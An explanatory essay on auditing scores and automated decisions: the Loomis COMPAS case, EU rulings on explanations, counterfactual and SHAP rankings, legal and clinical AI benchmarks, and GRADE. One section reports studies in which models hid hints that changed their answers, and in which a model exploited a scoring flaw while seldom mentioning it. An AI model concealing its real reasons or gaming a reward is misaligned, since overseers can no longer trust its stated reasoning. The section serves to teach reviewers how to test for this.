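In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. Prosecutors said that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, which covered offending before trial, reoffending in general and violence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on earlier supervision and the risk assessment.

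The court decided against him. It pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, including the answer that he had 12 previous arrests. He could also argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. He could not find out how COMPAS weighted the answers or turned them into a score. The court accepted this on condition that a score is never the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

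Loomis could check the data but not the calculation. If he had found that one of the 12 arrests belonged to somebody else, he would not have known whether correcting it lowered his score by two points or not at all. A German consumer can use SCHUFA's published points to work out the effect of a wrong address, although much less is at stake. The right to bring in other information is a weak substitute for seeing the calculation, because the defendant has to dispute a score without knowing how it was produced.

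The court also required reports with COMPAS scores to include four cautions for judges: the tool's method is a trade secret, no validation study for Wisconsin had been completed, some studies had raised questions about how it scores minority offenders, and it needs continued adjustment as populations change. The cautions are accurate, but a judge can't tell from them in which direction a score may be wrong or by how much.

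The evidence on construct validity was mixed. Reviewers for California's prison authority reported in 2007 that they had found no sound evidence that COMPAS assessed the needs it claimed to assess or predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A second California study in 2010 called it reliable, but while the scale for general reoffending reached the conventional benchmark, the scale for violence did not. The majority in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* wrote that it was in no position to evaluate such research. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. She thought the court had made a mistake in refusing Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

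### Questions to ask about a standard

An auditor can first check whether the standard is written down. The document should name the quantity predicted, the criteria, the weights and the cut-off, as well as less visible rules, such as what happens when a company leaves a question unanswered. To test the document, the auditor can give it to someone from another department, along with ten old files. If that person can't reproduce the labels, the document is missing something that affects the result.

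It is harder to establish whether the standard is justified, because the reasons for it mix facts with values. To test the factual reasons, the auditor can ask for evidence that might have counted against the choice. A hospital should be able to show how its score compares with signs of illness, and a lender should know when it last measured its losses. For the value judgements, the auditor can check how much the choice affects decisions. If moving the cut-off from 9% to 17% would change the decision for 3 applicants in 1,000, the lender's reasons matter much less than if it would change the decision for 200.

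The standard should also treat everyone equally. This may mean that the same score always leads to the same label, or that people who will not reoffend, or will repay, have the same risk of a wrong label whatever group they belong to. A court could bring the false positive rates for black and white defendants closer together by using a different cut-off for each group, but then two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race. The auditor can't choose between these aims for the institution. Once the institution has chosen, the auditor can check its records to see whether it kept to its choice and to find exceptions, such as applicants who got loans although their risk was above the cut-off.

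Finally, the auditor should ask who set the standard and whether they were entitled to set it for this use. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections selected COMPAS in 2012 for its correctional officers. Loomis's own report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence, but a judge still used them in sentencing. In Kentucky, the legislature requires sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment. People who object there know whom to hold responsible, though the requirement doesn't make the assessments more accurate. A bank can normally set its own cut-off within the law, since the money at risk is its own. A software company isn't similarly entitled to decide that a hospital should give extra care to the patients who cost the most. The auditor can ask the hospital who chose cost as the target, and when. If nobody there remembers making the choice,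 the vendor probably made it.

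## Testing the reasons given for a score or decision

The answer to why a loan was refused can mix an *explanation*, which describes what led to the output, with a *justification*, which gives reasons for accepting the output under a standard. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan. Its explanation is that the applicant's debts exceed 45% of her income, and its justification is that this limit protects borrowers from taking on too much debt.

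The distinction between explanations and justifications follows the French researchers Henin and Le Métayer. According to Tajouri and colleagues, the two researchers regard explanations as descriptive, and justifications as normative and dependent on something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm.

An explanation is a factual claim, so it can be false even when nobody can show that the judgement is wrong. Suppose a bank says it refused an applicant because her debts exceed 45% of her income, but it has lent to dozens of people above that limit and actually refused her because an employee disliked her address. The explanation is false even if her debts are as stated and the limit is sensible. The bank's records could show that the explanation is false, but no record could show in the same way that the bank should have lent to her.

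Unlike Henin and Le Métayer, Tajouri and colleagues think that a justification doesn't need an external norm, and that it is part of an argument meant to win the recipient's acceptance. Their case study of French university admissions shows why acceptance matters to the institution. Officials defended the admissions platform by pointing out that it complied with the law, but rejected applicants believed that good students deserved a place, so the defence did not persuade them. Henin and Le Métayer's definition is more useful for an audit, however. People sometimes accept bad reasons and reject good ones, so a reviewer needs to judge a justification by something other than the recipient's reaction.

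In the same case study, the head of a psychology department said that selecting by grades alone, without considering motivation, was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". A letter to a rejected applicant would be more likely to mention academic merit than these reasons.

### What the law requires

In the EU, a company that misdescribes how it scored somebody may be breaking the law. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check found that she was not creditworthy. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But that score showed very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that the information was false.

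The CJEU ruled that the GDPR entitles a woman profiled by Dun & Bradstreet to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so a plausible account of how a bureau might have scored her is not enough. If the real profiling differed from what the company had told her, the company has to explain the difference.

She must also be able to understand the explanation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could have used that list to check the explanation, but the CJEU did not require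 it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, point out that a company can choose the what-if examples that make its decisions look best, and that outsiders can't detect this without access to the model. For instance, a bureau could tell a borrower what would have happened if she had fewer credit cards, without telling her what would have happened if she lived elsewhere. They propose that a neutral body with access to the model should produce standardised explanations. This would improve on the CJEU's ruling, which lets an authority see trade secrets but doesn't require the authority to run the model and test what the company says.

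The Wiesbaden administrative court then applied the ruling to the woman who had been refused the EasyCredit loan. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must tell her which of her data it used and why they help to predict payment. It must list the factors from most to least influential on her score and say how changes in her data would alter the result. It must also say whether data about her neighbourhood played a part. SCHUFA can keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The data protection authority in Hesse has to intervene, but can choose how.

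PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November 2025, but IHK Saarland gives 19 December, the date of the court's press release. The court gave permission to appeal, including directly to Germany's Federal Administrative Court, so these requirements may not be final.

Some people fail to get an explanation because they can't prove that a score affected a decision. In OLG München's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), a man showed that three companies had turned him down, but not that his score was the reason. The Munich court told him it intended to reject his appeal. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires an actual automated decision. In that case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score, but the lower court had not established that any decision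 followed from it.

These rulings are hard on applicants, who may need an explanation to find out whether the score mattered. The Munich court thought the man could have called the lender's employee as a witness. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the court presumes that if a company pays for a bureau's scores, they strongly influence its decisions unless someone shows otherwise. This is easier for applicants and seems fairer, because the company and the bureau have the evidence.

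Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to state their specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to cite an internal policy or a failure to reach the passing score. According to the regulation's official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the factors that actually counted, even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to credit. The lender doesn't have to explain why the factor counted against her.

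The Act makes no exception for complicated models. The duty is in the statute, so it remained in force when the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, withdrew 67 guidance documents on consumer finance in May 2025.

### Changing the inputs of a scoring model

To test a stated reason, an auditor can change the relevant input, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. Tajouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it prefers to hire people who live nearby, to support the local economy. An auditor could take a successful application and replace the address with one in a poorer district at the same distance from the office. If the software now rejects the application, distance can't be the reason.

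The auditor needs the original data and the same version of the model. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can contest a rule or input that was never recorded.

Changing one input at a time can mislead when factors overlap. Suppose a model starts with a 4% risk of default. It adds 20 percentage points if the applicant has missed an instalment, used up her overdraft, or both, and another 6 points if she moved in the past year. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses an applicant with all three factors, whose risk is 4 + 20 + 6 = 30%.

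| Change to her data | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Refuse |
| No missed instalment | 30% | Refuse |
| Overdraft not used up | 30% | Refuse |
| No recent move | 24% | Refuse |
| No missed instalment and overdraft not used up | 10% | Lend |

A bank refuses an applicant who has moved, missed an instalment and had an overdraft. When the auditor changes one input at a time, only the move seems to matter, but the bank would have refused her without it. The missed instalment and the overdraft were each enough for a refusal, so the auditor discovers that they were the reason only by changing both together.

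### Why two rankings can differ

A popular method called SHAP deals with the overlap differently. It divides the gap between a starting value and the final prediction among the factors. It does this by averaging what each factor adds over every order in which one could introduce them. In the example, whichever of the missed instalment and the overdraft comes first adds 20 points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half of the time, so each gets 10 points. The move adds 6 points in every order. The result is

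4 + 10 + 10 + 6 = 30

(SHAP normally starts from the model's average prediction, but 4% keeps the arithmetic simple.)

The move is therefore the most important factor when the auditor changes one input at a time, and the least important according to SHAP. Neither result is an error, because changing one input measures what would happen if only that input were different, while SHAP divides the whole increase in risk among the inputs. An order to rank factors "by influence", such as the one from Wiesbaden, has no single answer until somebody chooses the method. A reviewer should ask which method the company used and whether it chose the method before seeing the ranking.

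American law allows this ambiguity. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender choose its reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for length of residence and 40 for payment history. People who just passed average 45 and 52, and all applicants average 40 and 75. Compared with those who just passed, she is 25 points short on residence and 12 short on payment history, so her main weakness is residence. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 and 35 points short, so her main weakness is payment history. If she wants to improve her chances, she could draw quite different lessons depending on which reason she is given.

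Other methods explain a simplified copy of the model. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an applicant's data, records the model's predictions and fits a simple formula to them. The stated reasons come from that formula, which may be a poor approximation of the model. *Justifiability and AI* notes the criticism that such methods merely provide rationalisations after the fact. This is fair if nobody compares the formula with the model, but an auditor can often do so. If the formula implies that removing one past default would lower the risk by 10 points, the auditor can remove that default from the data and see what the model predicts.

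Even an accurate explanation may not help someone who thinks the decision was wrong. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with another 200 euros of monthly income. This helps her plan a new application. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls this aim recourse, where the person accepts the decision as correct but wants a different result. If she contests the decision because she believes it was incorrect, she needs to know whether the bank recorded her salary properly and why it set the income requirement where it did. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that she could also use information that is not strictly an explanation, such as how uncertain the model was about her case.

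### Reasons written by a language model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a *chain of thought*, may leave out something that influenced the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it. Reasoning is *faithful* if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the clue. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the clue in 25% of these cases on average,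 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. These figures are adjusted for answers that would have changed by chance.

Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens (words or parts of words) when it left out the clue, compared with 1,439 when it acknowledged the clue. A reviewer who trusts detailed reasoning more than brief reasoning could therefore put more trust in the less honest explanations.

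In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a clue was too complicated for models to use without working through it, their written reasoning almost always revealed that they had used it. This suggests that written reasoning is most reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model doesn't need to work anything out to be influenced by a professor's opinion, or by things an auditor of loan decisions would worry about, such as an applicant's name or a manager's casual remark.

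Both studies used models available in 2025, so their percentages may not apply to newer ones, but an auditor can run the same kind of test on whatever system is in use. Suppose a bank's assistant recommends approval for 200 loan files. The auditor adds the sentence "The branch manager has doubts about this applicant" to each file, and the assistant now recommends refusing 30 of them. Its reasons mention the manager in 6 of the 30. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the auditor also runs the original files a second time, and 4 switch to refusal. So the remark probably caused about 26 refusals, and the assistant's reasons mentioned it in at most 6 of those, or 23%.

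The auditor can also remove a reason that the assistant did state. If the assistant recommends knee surgery because the patient plays football every week, the auditor can delete that detail and ask again. If the recommendation changes, that is good evidence that the football mattered. An unchanged recommendation is harder to interpret, because the football may have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient, like the missed instalment and the used-up overdraft.

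Such tests detect only the influences that someone thinks to test. An assistant that always discloses the manager's doubts could still react to applicants' names without saying so.

### When a good justification is enough

Suppose the assistant refuses one of those loans because of the manager's remark, but writes a careful page explaining the refusal by the applicant's small savings and irregular work. A reviewer checks the page against the bank's policy and gives it full marks. The explanation may deserve them, but the reviewer hasn't tested whether it gives the real reason for the refusal. The marks therefore don't show how the assistant will treat the next applicant with small savings and irregular work if no manager has commented on her.

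One could reply that a sound argument is valuable whoever or whatever produced it. A proof is valid if every step follows, even if the mathematician first guessed the theorem in a dream. Muralidharan and Savulescu make a related argument that helping people understand why an algorithm's decision is correct serves goals such as procedural fairness and contestability better than opening the algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny.

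The reply holds when a reader can check all the premises and the standard allows only one result. For example, if a lease requires three months' notice and the landlord gave two, the notice was too short, however a model arrived at that answer. If a bank's policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 45% of their income and an applicant's are 52%, a reviewer can confirm that refusal was right under the policy, even if the assistant was really reacting to the manager. The bank would still have to correct its explanation, because the law requires it to give the reasons it actually applied.

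Good reasons are much weaker evidence for a decision when the standard leaves room for judgement. A lender could argue equally well for or against lending to somebody with a 14% risk of default. If an assistant can do the same, something other than its stated reasons may determine which case it makes for each applicant. A reviewer can test this by asking it to argue for the opposite decision. If the second argument is as convincing as the first, the quality of the first is little evidence that the lender decided correctly.

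A good justification also doesn't show that a decision met a standard that forbids certain reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from refusing people because of their race or religion. Suppose a lender turns down a Black applicant because her savings are too small under its policy, but waives the same rule for White applicants. Its refusal letter may describe her savings accurately and cite a reasonable policy. To discover the discrimination, an auditor has to check how the lender treated the White applicants, or change her race in the file and run the system again.

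## Judging the use of evidence in medical and legal advice

When an assistant cites a guideline or a court ruling to justify its advice, the reviewer can look it up. *Grounding* is whether a cited source or record supports the claim it is cited for. It differs from faithfulness because a model can cite a ruling that fully supports its answer without having used that ruling to reach it.

Suppose an assistant tells a tenant, "In 2015 the state's appeals court held that an eviction fails if the landlord gives short notice, so you will win." A reviewer can ask five questions about this advice.

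| Question | How to answer it | Verification or review |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a court database, a journal or the patient's file | Verification |
| Does it say what the answer claims? | Read the passage | Mostly verification, but review if the passage is open to interpretation |
| Is it current and applicable? | Check its date, later rulings and where it applies, then compare its facts with the tenant's | Verification of the dates and jurisdiction, review of whether the facts are similar enough |
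| Did the assistant consider contrary evidence? | Search for such evidence and see whether the answer deals with it | Verification that the answer omits a particular source, review of how much the omission matters |
| Does the conclusion go further than the evidence? | Compare the wording of the advice with that of the source | Mostly review |

The reviewer might find that the ruling exists and still stands, but concerned a shop, not a flat. A later ruling might have let a landlord correct the notice. Even without these problems, one favourable ruling is not enough to justify saying "you will win".

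### Real sources and wrong claims

Invented sources are the best-known failure. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show what share of court filings contain such errors. The State Bar of California has proposed amending its rules to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

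An error takes longer to discover when the cited source is real but does not support the claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant American legal publishers. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, but the court held the opposite.

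Researchers can misreport sources too. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) says that Magesh and colleagues found "fabricated citations" in 17–33% of responses. But their definition shows that they counted every response that made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and many of their examples involve real cases.

A ruling can also be real and accurately described but no longer be law. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, described a rule on car searches from the case *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned *Arturo D.* In another answer, it described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that had struck the law down.

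A missing citation can be a warning sign. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the Westlaw tool often stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases marked as bad law. If so, the reader gets the outdated rule without the source that would have shown it was outdated.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source supports a claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings, and has the right status. A reviewer can look up most of these. But good lawyers may disagree about whether a ruling about a shop should also protect somebody's home, because that is a matter of legal argument.

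### Correct answers and grounded answers

Magesh and colleagues judged correctness and grounding separately. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded, because that case established the right. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, is correct but *misgrounded*, because *Miranda* is about police questioning. "Yes" without a source is correct but *ungrounded*. They called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key claims.

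The misgrounded answer is harmful even though its "yes" is correct. A lawyer who copies it into a brief will cite a case that doesn't help the client, and may trust the tool's next citation because this answer was right.

The researchers publicly registered 202 questions before putting them to each tool, so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Lexis+ AI gave correct and grounded answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. The Westlaw tool gave correct and grounded answers to 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include a false statement.

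A third tool, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. When incomplete answers are excluded, it hallucinated in nearly half of the rest, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A tool can therefore have a low hallucination rate because it seldom gives a complete answer.

These figures are out of date, because the researchers ran their questions in spring 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool shortly afterwards. But the distinction between correct and grounded answers is still useful for testing newer products.

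Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test by a company that evaluates AI products, gave separate marks for accuracy and sources. Lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 American legal questions without knowing who or what had written the answers. These came from ChatGPT, three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers working without generative AI. ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the legal products scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. On one question that required a survey of all 50 states, ChatGPT and the lawyers gave substantively correct answers but cited only a handful of public sources.

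Vals AI combined the marks into a total, with accuracy counting for 50%, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. Such totals are hard to interpret. An answer with full marks for accuracy and presentation but none for sources would get 60%, while one with half marks for accuracy and full marks for the rest would get 75%. Someone acting on the advice would probably prefer the first answer, but neither would be safe to file in court.

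Vals AI let companies withdraw their products before publication, and at least one of the participants is its customer. The test also didn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, did test newer tools from those two publishers. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in US states, such as whether Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Judging by the numbers of errors, the right answer was "no" to roughly 55–60% of the questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would have got that share right.

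The tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were right, so a lawyer would need to check what it found. For Alaska, it answered "yes" and cited unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its "yes" answers but found only 29% of the laws, so a lawyer would need to search for the ones it missed. Westlaw's tool may have been at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background information.

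The answer key was also incomplete. It came from a compilation that takes lawyers at the US Department of Labor more than six months to produce. STARA, a research tool that some of the paper's authors had helped to build, initially scored 83%. The researchers checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes and found that many were correct answers that the department had missed. The compilation omitted, for example, programmes in Maryland and Vermont that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits. STARA's corrected score was 92%.

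The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so the fair comparison is with STARA's original 83%. Some corrections also required judgement. For example, the researchers counted Minnesota because it runs a scheme they consider functionally equivalent, but a stricter reader might have left it out.

The tests that found a 33% hallucination rate for Westlaw in 2024 and a 42% error rate in 2026 covered different products and different questions, so the higher figure doesn't show that Westlaw got worse. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, although the products change quickly.

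### Searching a patient's file

In medicine, the evidence for a judgement is often scattered across a patient's file. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find it. Clinicians wrote 25 types of question, and the researchers applied each to 30 patients in an anonymised database from one American medical centre, giving 750 cases. They tested 16 systems, each combining a model with a *harness*, the software that lets the model search files, run calculations and write a report.

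One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems had to use a published standard based on creatinine, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the kidneys fail. A rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline, counts as an injury. If the baseline is 1.0 and the values after the scan are 1.1 and 1.4, the answer is yes, because 1.4 is 0.4 above the baseline. If the only value after the scan is 1.1, the right verdict is "lack of data", because a later value might have been higher. If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the right verdict is "medically ambiguous", because the standard doesn't apply.

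The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, gave the right verdict in 76.1% of cases, and the worst in 65.3%. The researchers also measured how the systems used evidence. The table gives the range of average scores across the 16 systems.

| Measure | What it counts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Record-identifier precision | Share of the cited patient, admission and note numbers that occur in records the system retrieved | 98.5–100% |
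| Claim-level precision | Share of the report's individual claims that the cited evidence supports | 86.9–97.1% |
| Retrieval coverage | Share of the required parts of the file that the system searched | 68.9–90.0% |
| Finding coverage | Share of the required findings that the report addresses | 60.4–84.3% |
| Policy citation support | Share of guideline citations, among those that lead to a real passage, that support the claim | 46.7–81.4% |
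| Governing-document recall | Share of the guidelines governing the question that the report cites | 40.7–70.3% |

The systems almost never invented a record number, so checking only whether sources exist would have made them all look excellent. They did worse at finding and reporting everything the question required. A report can have perfect claim-level precision and still give the wrong verdict. In the kidney example, a report might correctly cite the baseline of 1.0 and the later value of 1.1 but omit the 1.4.

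Systems with more precise citations were not more accurate. The rank correlation between claim-level precision and accuracy was −0.28, but 16 systems are too few for this to be good evidence of a relationship in either direction. GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both had a claim-level precision of 96.4%, but GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 76.1% and GPT-5.4-mini 66.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a lower precision, 88.4%, but was almost as accurate as GPT-5.5, at 75.6%. Chatrath and colleagues found that precision depended mostly on the harness and accuracy mostly on the model.

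Citations may still help a reviewer decide whether to trust a particular report. The correlation compares whole systems, so it doesn't show whether a given system is more often right when its citations are good.

In a smaller experiment with five systems and 148 cases, withholding the guidelines did not reliably change the accuracy of the verdicts. The systems may have learned the guidelines in training, or the questions may have contained enough information without them. A correct citation of a guideline is therefore weak evidence that the system needed the guideline to reach its verdict.

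### Right verdicts without the required work

Clinicians also wrote a list for each type of question of what a system must do and must not do. A system must not, for example, treat the time when a doctor ordered a scan as the time when the scan took place. Each item is worth one or two points. The process score is

(points for required steps − points for prohibited shortcuts) / points available for required steps

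with a minimum of zero. If ten points are available and a system earns seven but takes a two-point shortcut, it scores (7 − 2) / 10 = 50%. A language model does the marking from the report and a log of the system's searches, so a system gets no credit for claiming a search that the log contradicts.

*Defect-free accuracy* counts a verdict only if it is correct and the system took no prohibited shortcut. Scores on this measure were 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower than ordinary accuracy, and the ranking of the systems changed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, while GPT-5.5 fell only to 71.3%.

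One case shows what this measure can miss. A patient with cirrhosis came to hospital with fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver disease. An infection of the fluid could have triggered the confusion, but the file contained no test of the fluid, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection. The right verdict was "lack of data", but 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, and seven claimed that there was no infection.

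Only three systems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.7-Plus, reached the right verdict. None of them completed any of the five required steps, such as confirming that doctors had investigated the main possible causes. They stated confidences of 0%, 95% and 50%. If all 16 systems had picked at random from the four verdicts, about four would have been right, so three correct verdicts are poor evidence of good reasoning.

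Yet these three answers count fully towards defect-free accuracy, because the systems took no prohibited shortcuts. Their process score for the case is zero. Only GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that doctors had failed to investigate an important possible cause, but it still answered "no". A reviewer needs both the process score and the verdict to see that Sol found the gap in the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

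The reference verdicts are uncertain. Three AI models produced them by majority vote, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases where all three disagreed. Clinicians also checked a sample of 70 majority verdicts and agreed with 64, including all 46 that were unanimous. But they saw the models' reports rather than the patient files, so they would probably have missed any evidence that all three models had overlooked. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that produced the verdicts, one of the models being tested, and the model that marked the reports.

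### Turning physicians' criteria into a score

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) marks answers in conversations about health using *rubrics*, which are written lists of physicians' criteria. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the test. It contains 5,000 conversations on seven themes and marks answers along five dimensions.

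Suppose a woman writes that her father has had chest pain for 20 minutes. A rubric might award 10 points if the answer tells her to call an ambulance immediately, 4 if it asks about breathlessness and 2 if it explains why chest pain can be dangerous. It might deduct 8 if the answer suggests waiting until morning. An answer that recommends an ambulance and explains the danger, but doesn't ask about breathlessness, would score 12 out of 16, or 75%. If it also said that waiting until morning was an option, it would score 4 out of 16, or 25%.

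A reviewer can usually verify whether the answer mentions an ambulance, though physicians may disagree about whether it meets a vaguer criterion. Giving the ambulance 10 points and the question about breathlessness 4 is a value judgement. With other weights, a reassuring answer that omits the ambulance might look acceptable.

According to the survey, the leading models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower. The models were still weak at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A hospital that looks only at the average could therefore choose a model that usually gives good advice but sometimes fails to recognise a heart attack.

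The successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), tests how well AI helps clinicians. Corti's *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, a company's page about its own product, describes 525 tasks in consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and agreed on the criteria for each answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product scored 59.0, its underlying model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.1, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists a later score of 66.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but its figures come from the developers and nobody has verified them.

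These results don't show that doctors gave worse advice. A physician who answers a colleague in three good sentences may score lower than one who writes a longer answer. Vals AI suspected this in its legal test, where the lawyers' shorter answers often earned only part of the marks. Researchers could test whether length affected the physicians' scores by asking them to expand their answers and measuring how much the scores rise.

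The total is also a weak measure of grounding. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says the rubrics assess qualities such as accuracy, safety, communication and completeness. An answer could do well on these and still cite a study that doesn't support its claims. To judge the use of evidence, a reviewer has to look at the marks for individual criteria and then read the sources.

### Strong evidence for a conditional recommendation

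A source can be real, current and well supported without justifying the advice an assistant draws from it. GRADE, a system used in many medical guidelines, helps reviewers notice this gap because it rates the evidence and the recommendation separately.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, "high" means that the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate. The paper acknowledges that dividing a continuous scale into four levels is somewhat arbitrary.

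Recommendations are either strong or conditional (some guidelines say "weak"). According to *The British Society of Gastroenterology/UK-PBC primary biliary cholangitis treatment and management guidelines*, the strength depends on the balance of benefits and harms, the quality of the evidence, how much patients' values differ, and the cost. A strong recommendation means most informed patients would choose the treatment.

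Suppose large, well-run trials show with high certainty that, compared with physiotherapy for a torn meniscus, surgery gets 20 more patients in 100 back to sport within a year but leaves 5 more with a permanently stiff knee. These figures are invented. If a keen football player considers a stiff knee twice as bad as a return to sport is good, the balance for her is 20 × 1 − 5 × 2 = 10, which favours surgery. If someone who rarely exercises considers it ten times as bad, the balance for him is 20 × 1 − 5 × 10 = −30, which favours physiotherapy.

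Surgery is the better choice for patients who consider a stiff knee less than 4 times (20 / 5) as bad as a return to sport is good. If a survey found that 55% of patients put this ratio below 4 and 45% put it above, the panel should recommend surgery only conditionally, even though the evidence is as certain as before. If 95% put it below 4, and the cost was acceptable, a strong recommendation would make sense. More trials could make the 20 and the 5 more precise, but patients would still differ in how much they care about sport.

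According to *ENGINE*, a paper on developing future guidelines, low-certainty evidence can't justify a strong recommendation by itself, but a panel may upgrade a weaker recommendation. It might do so because a disease is usually fatal without treatment. An auditor who finds a strong recommendation based on weak evidence should therefore look for the panel's reason before calling the recommendation a mistake.

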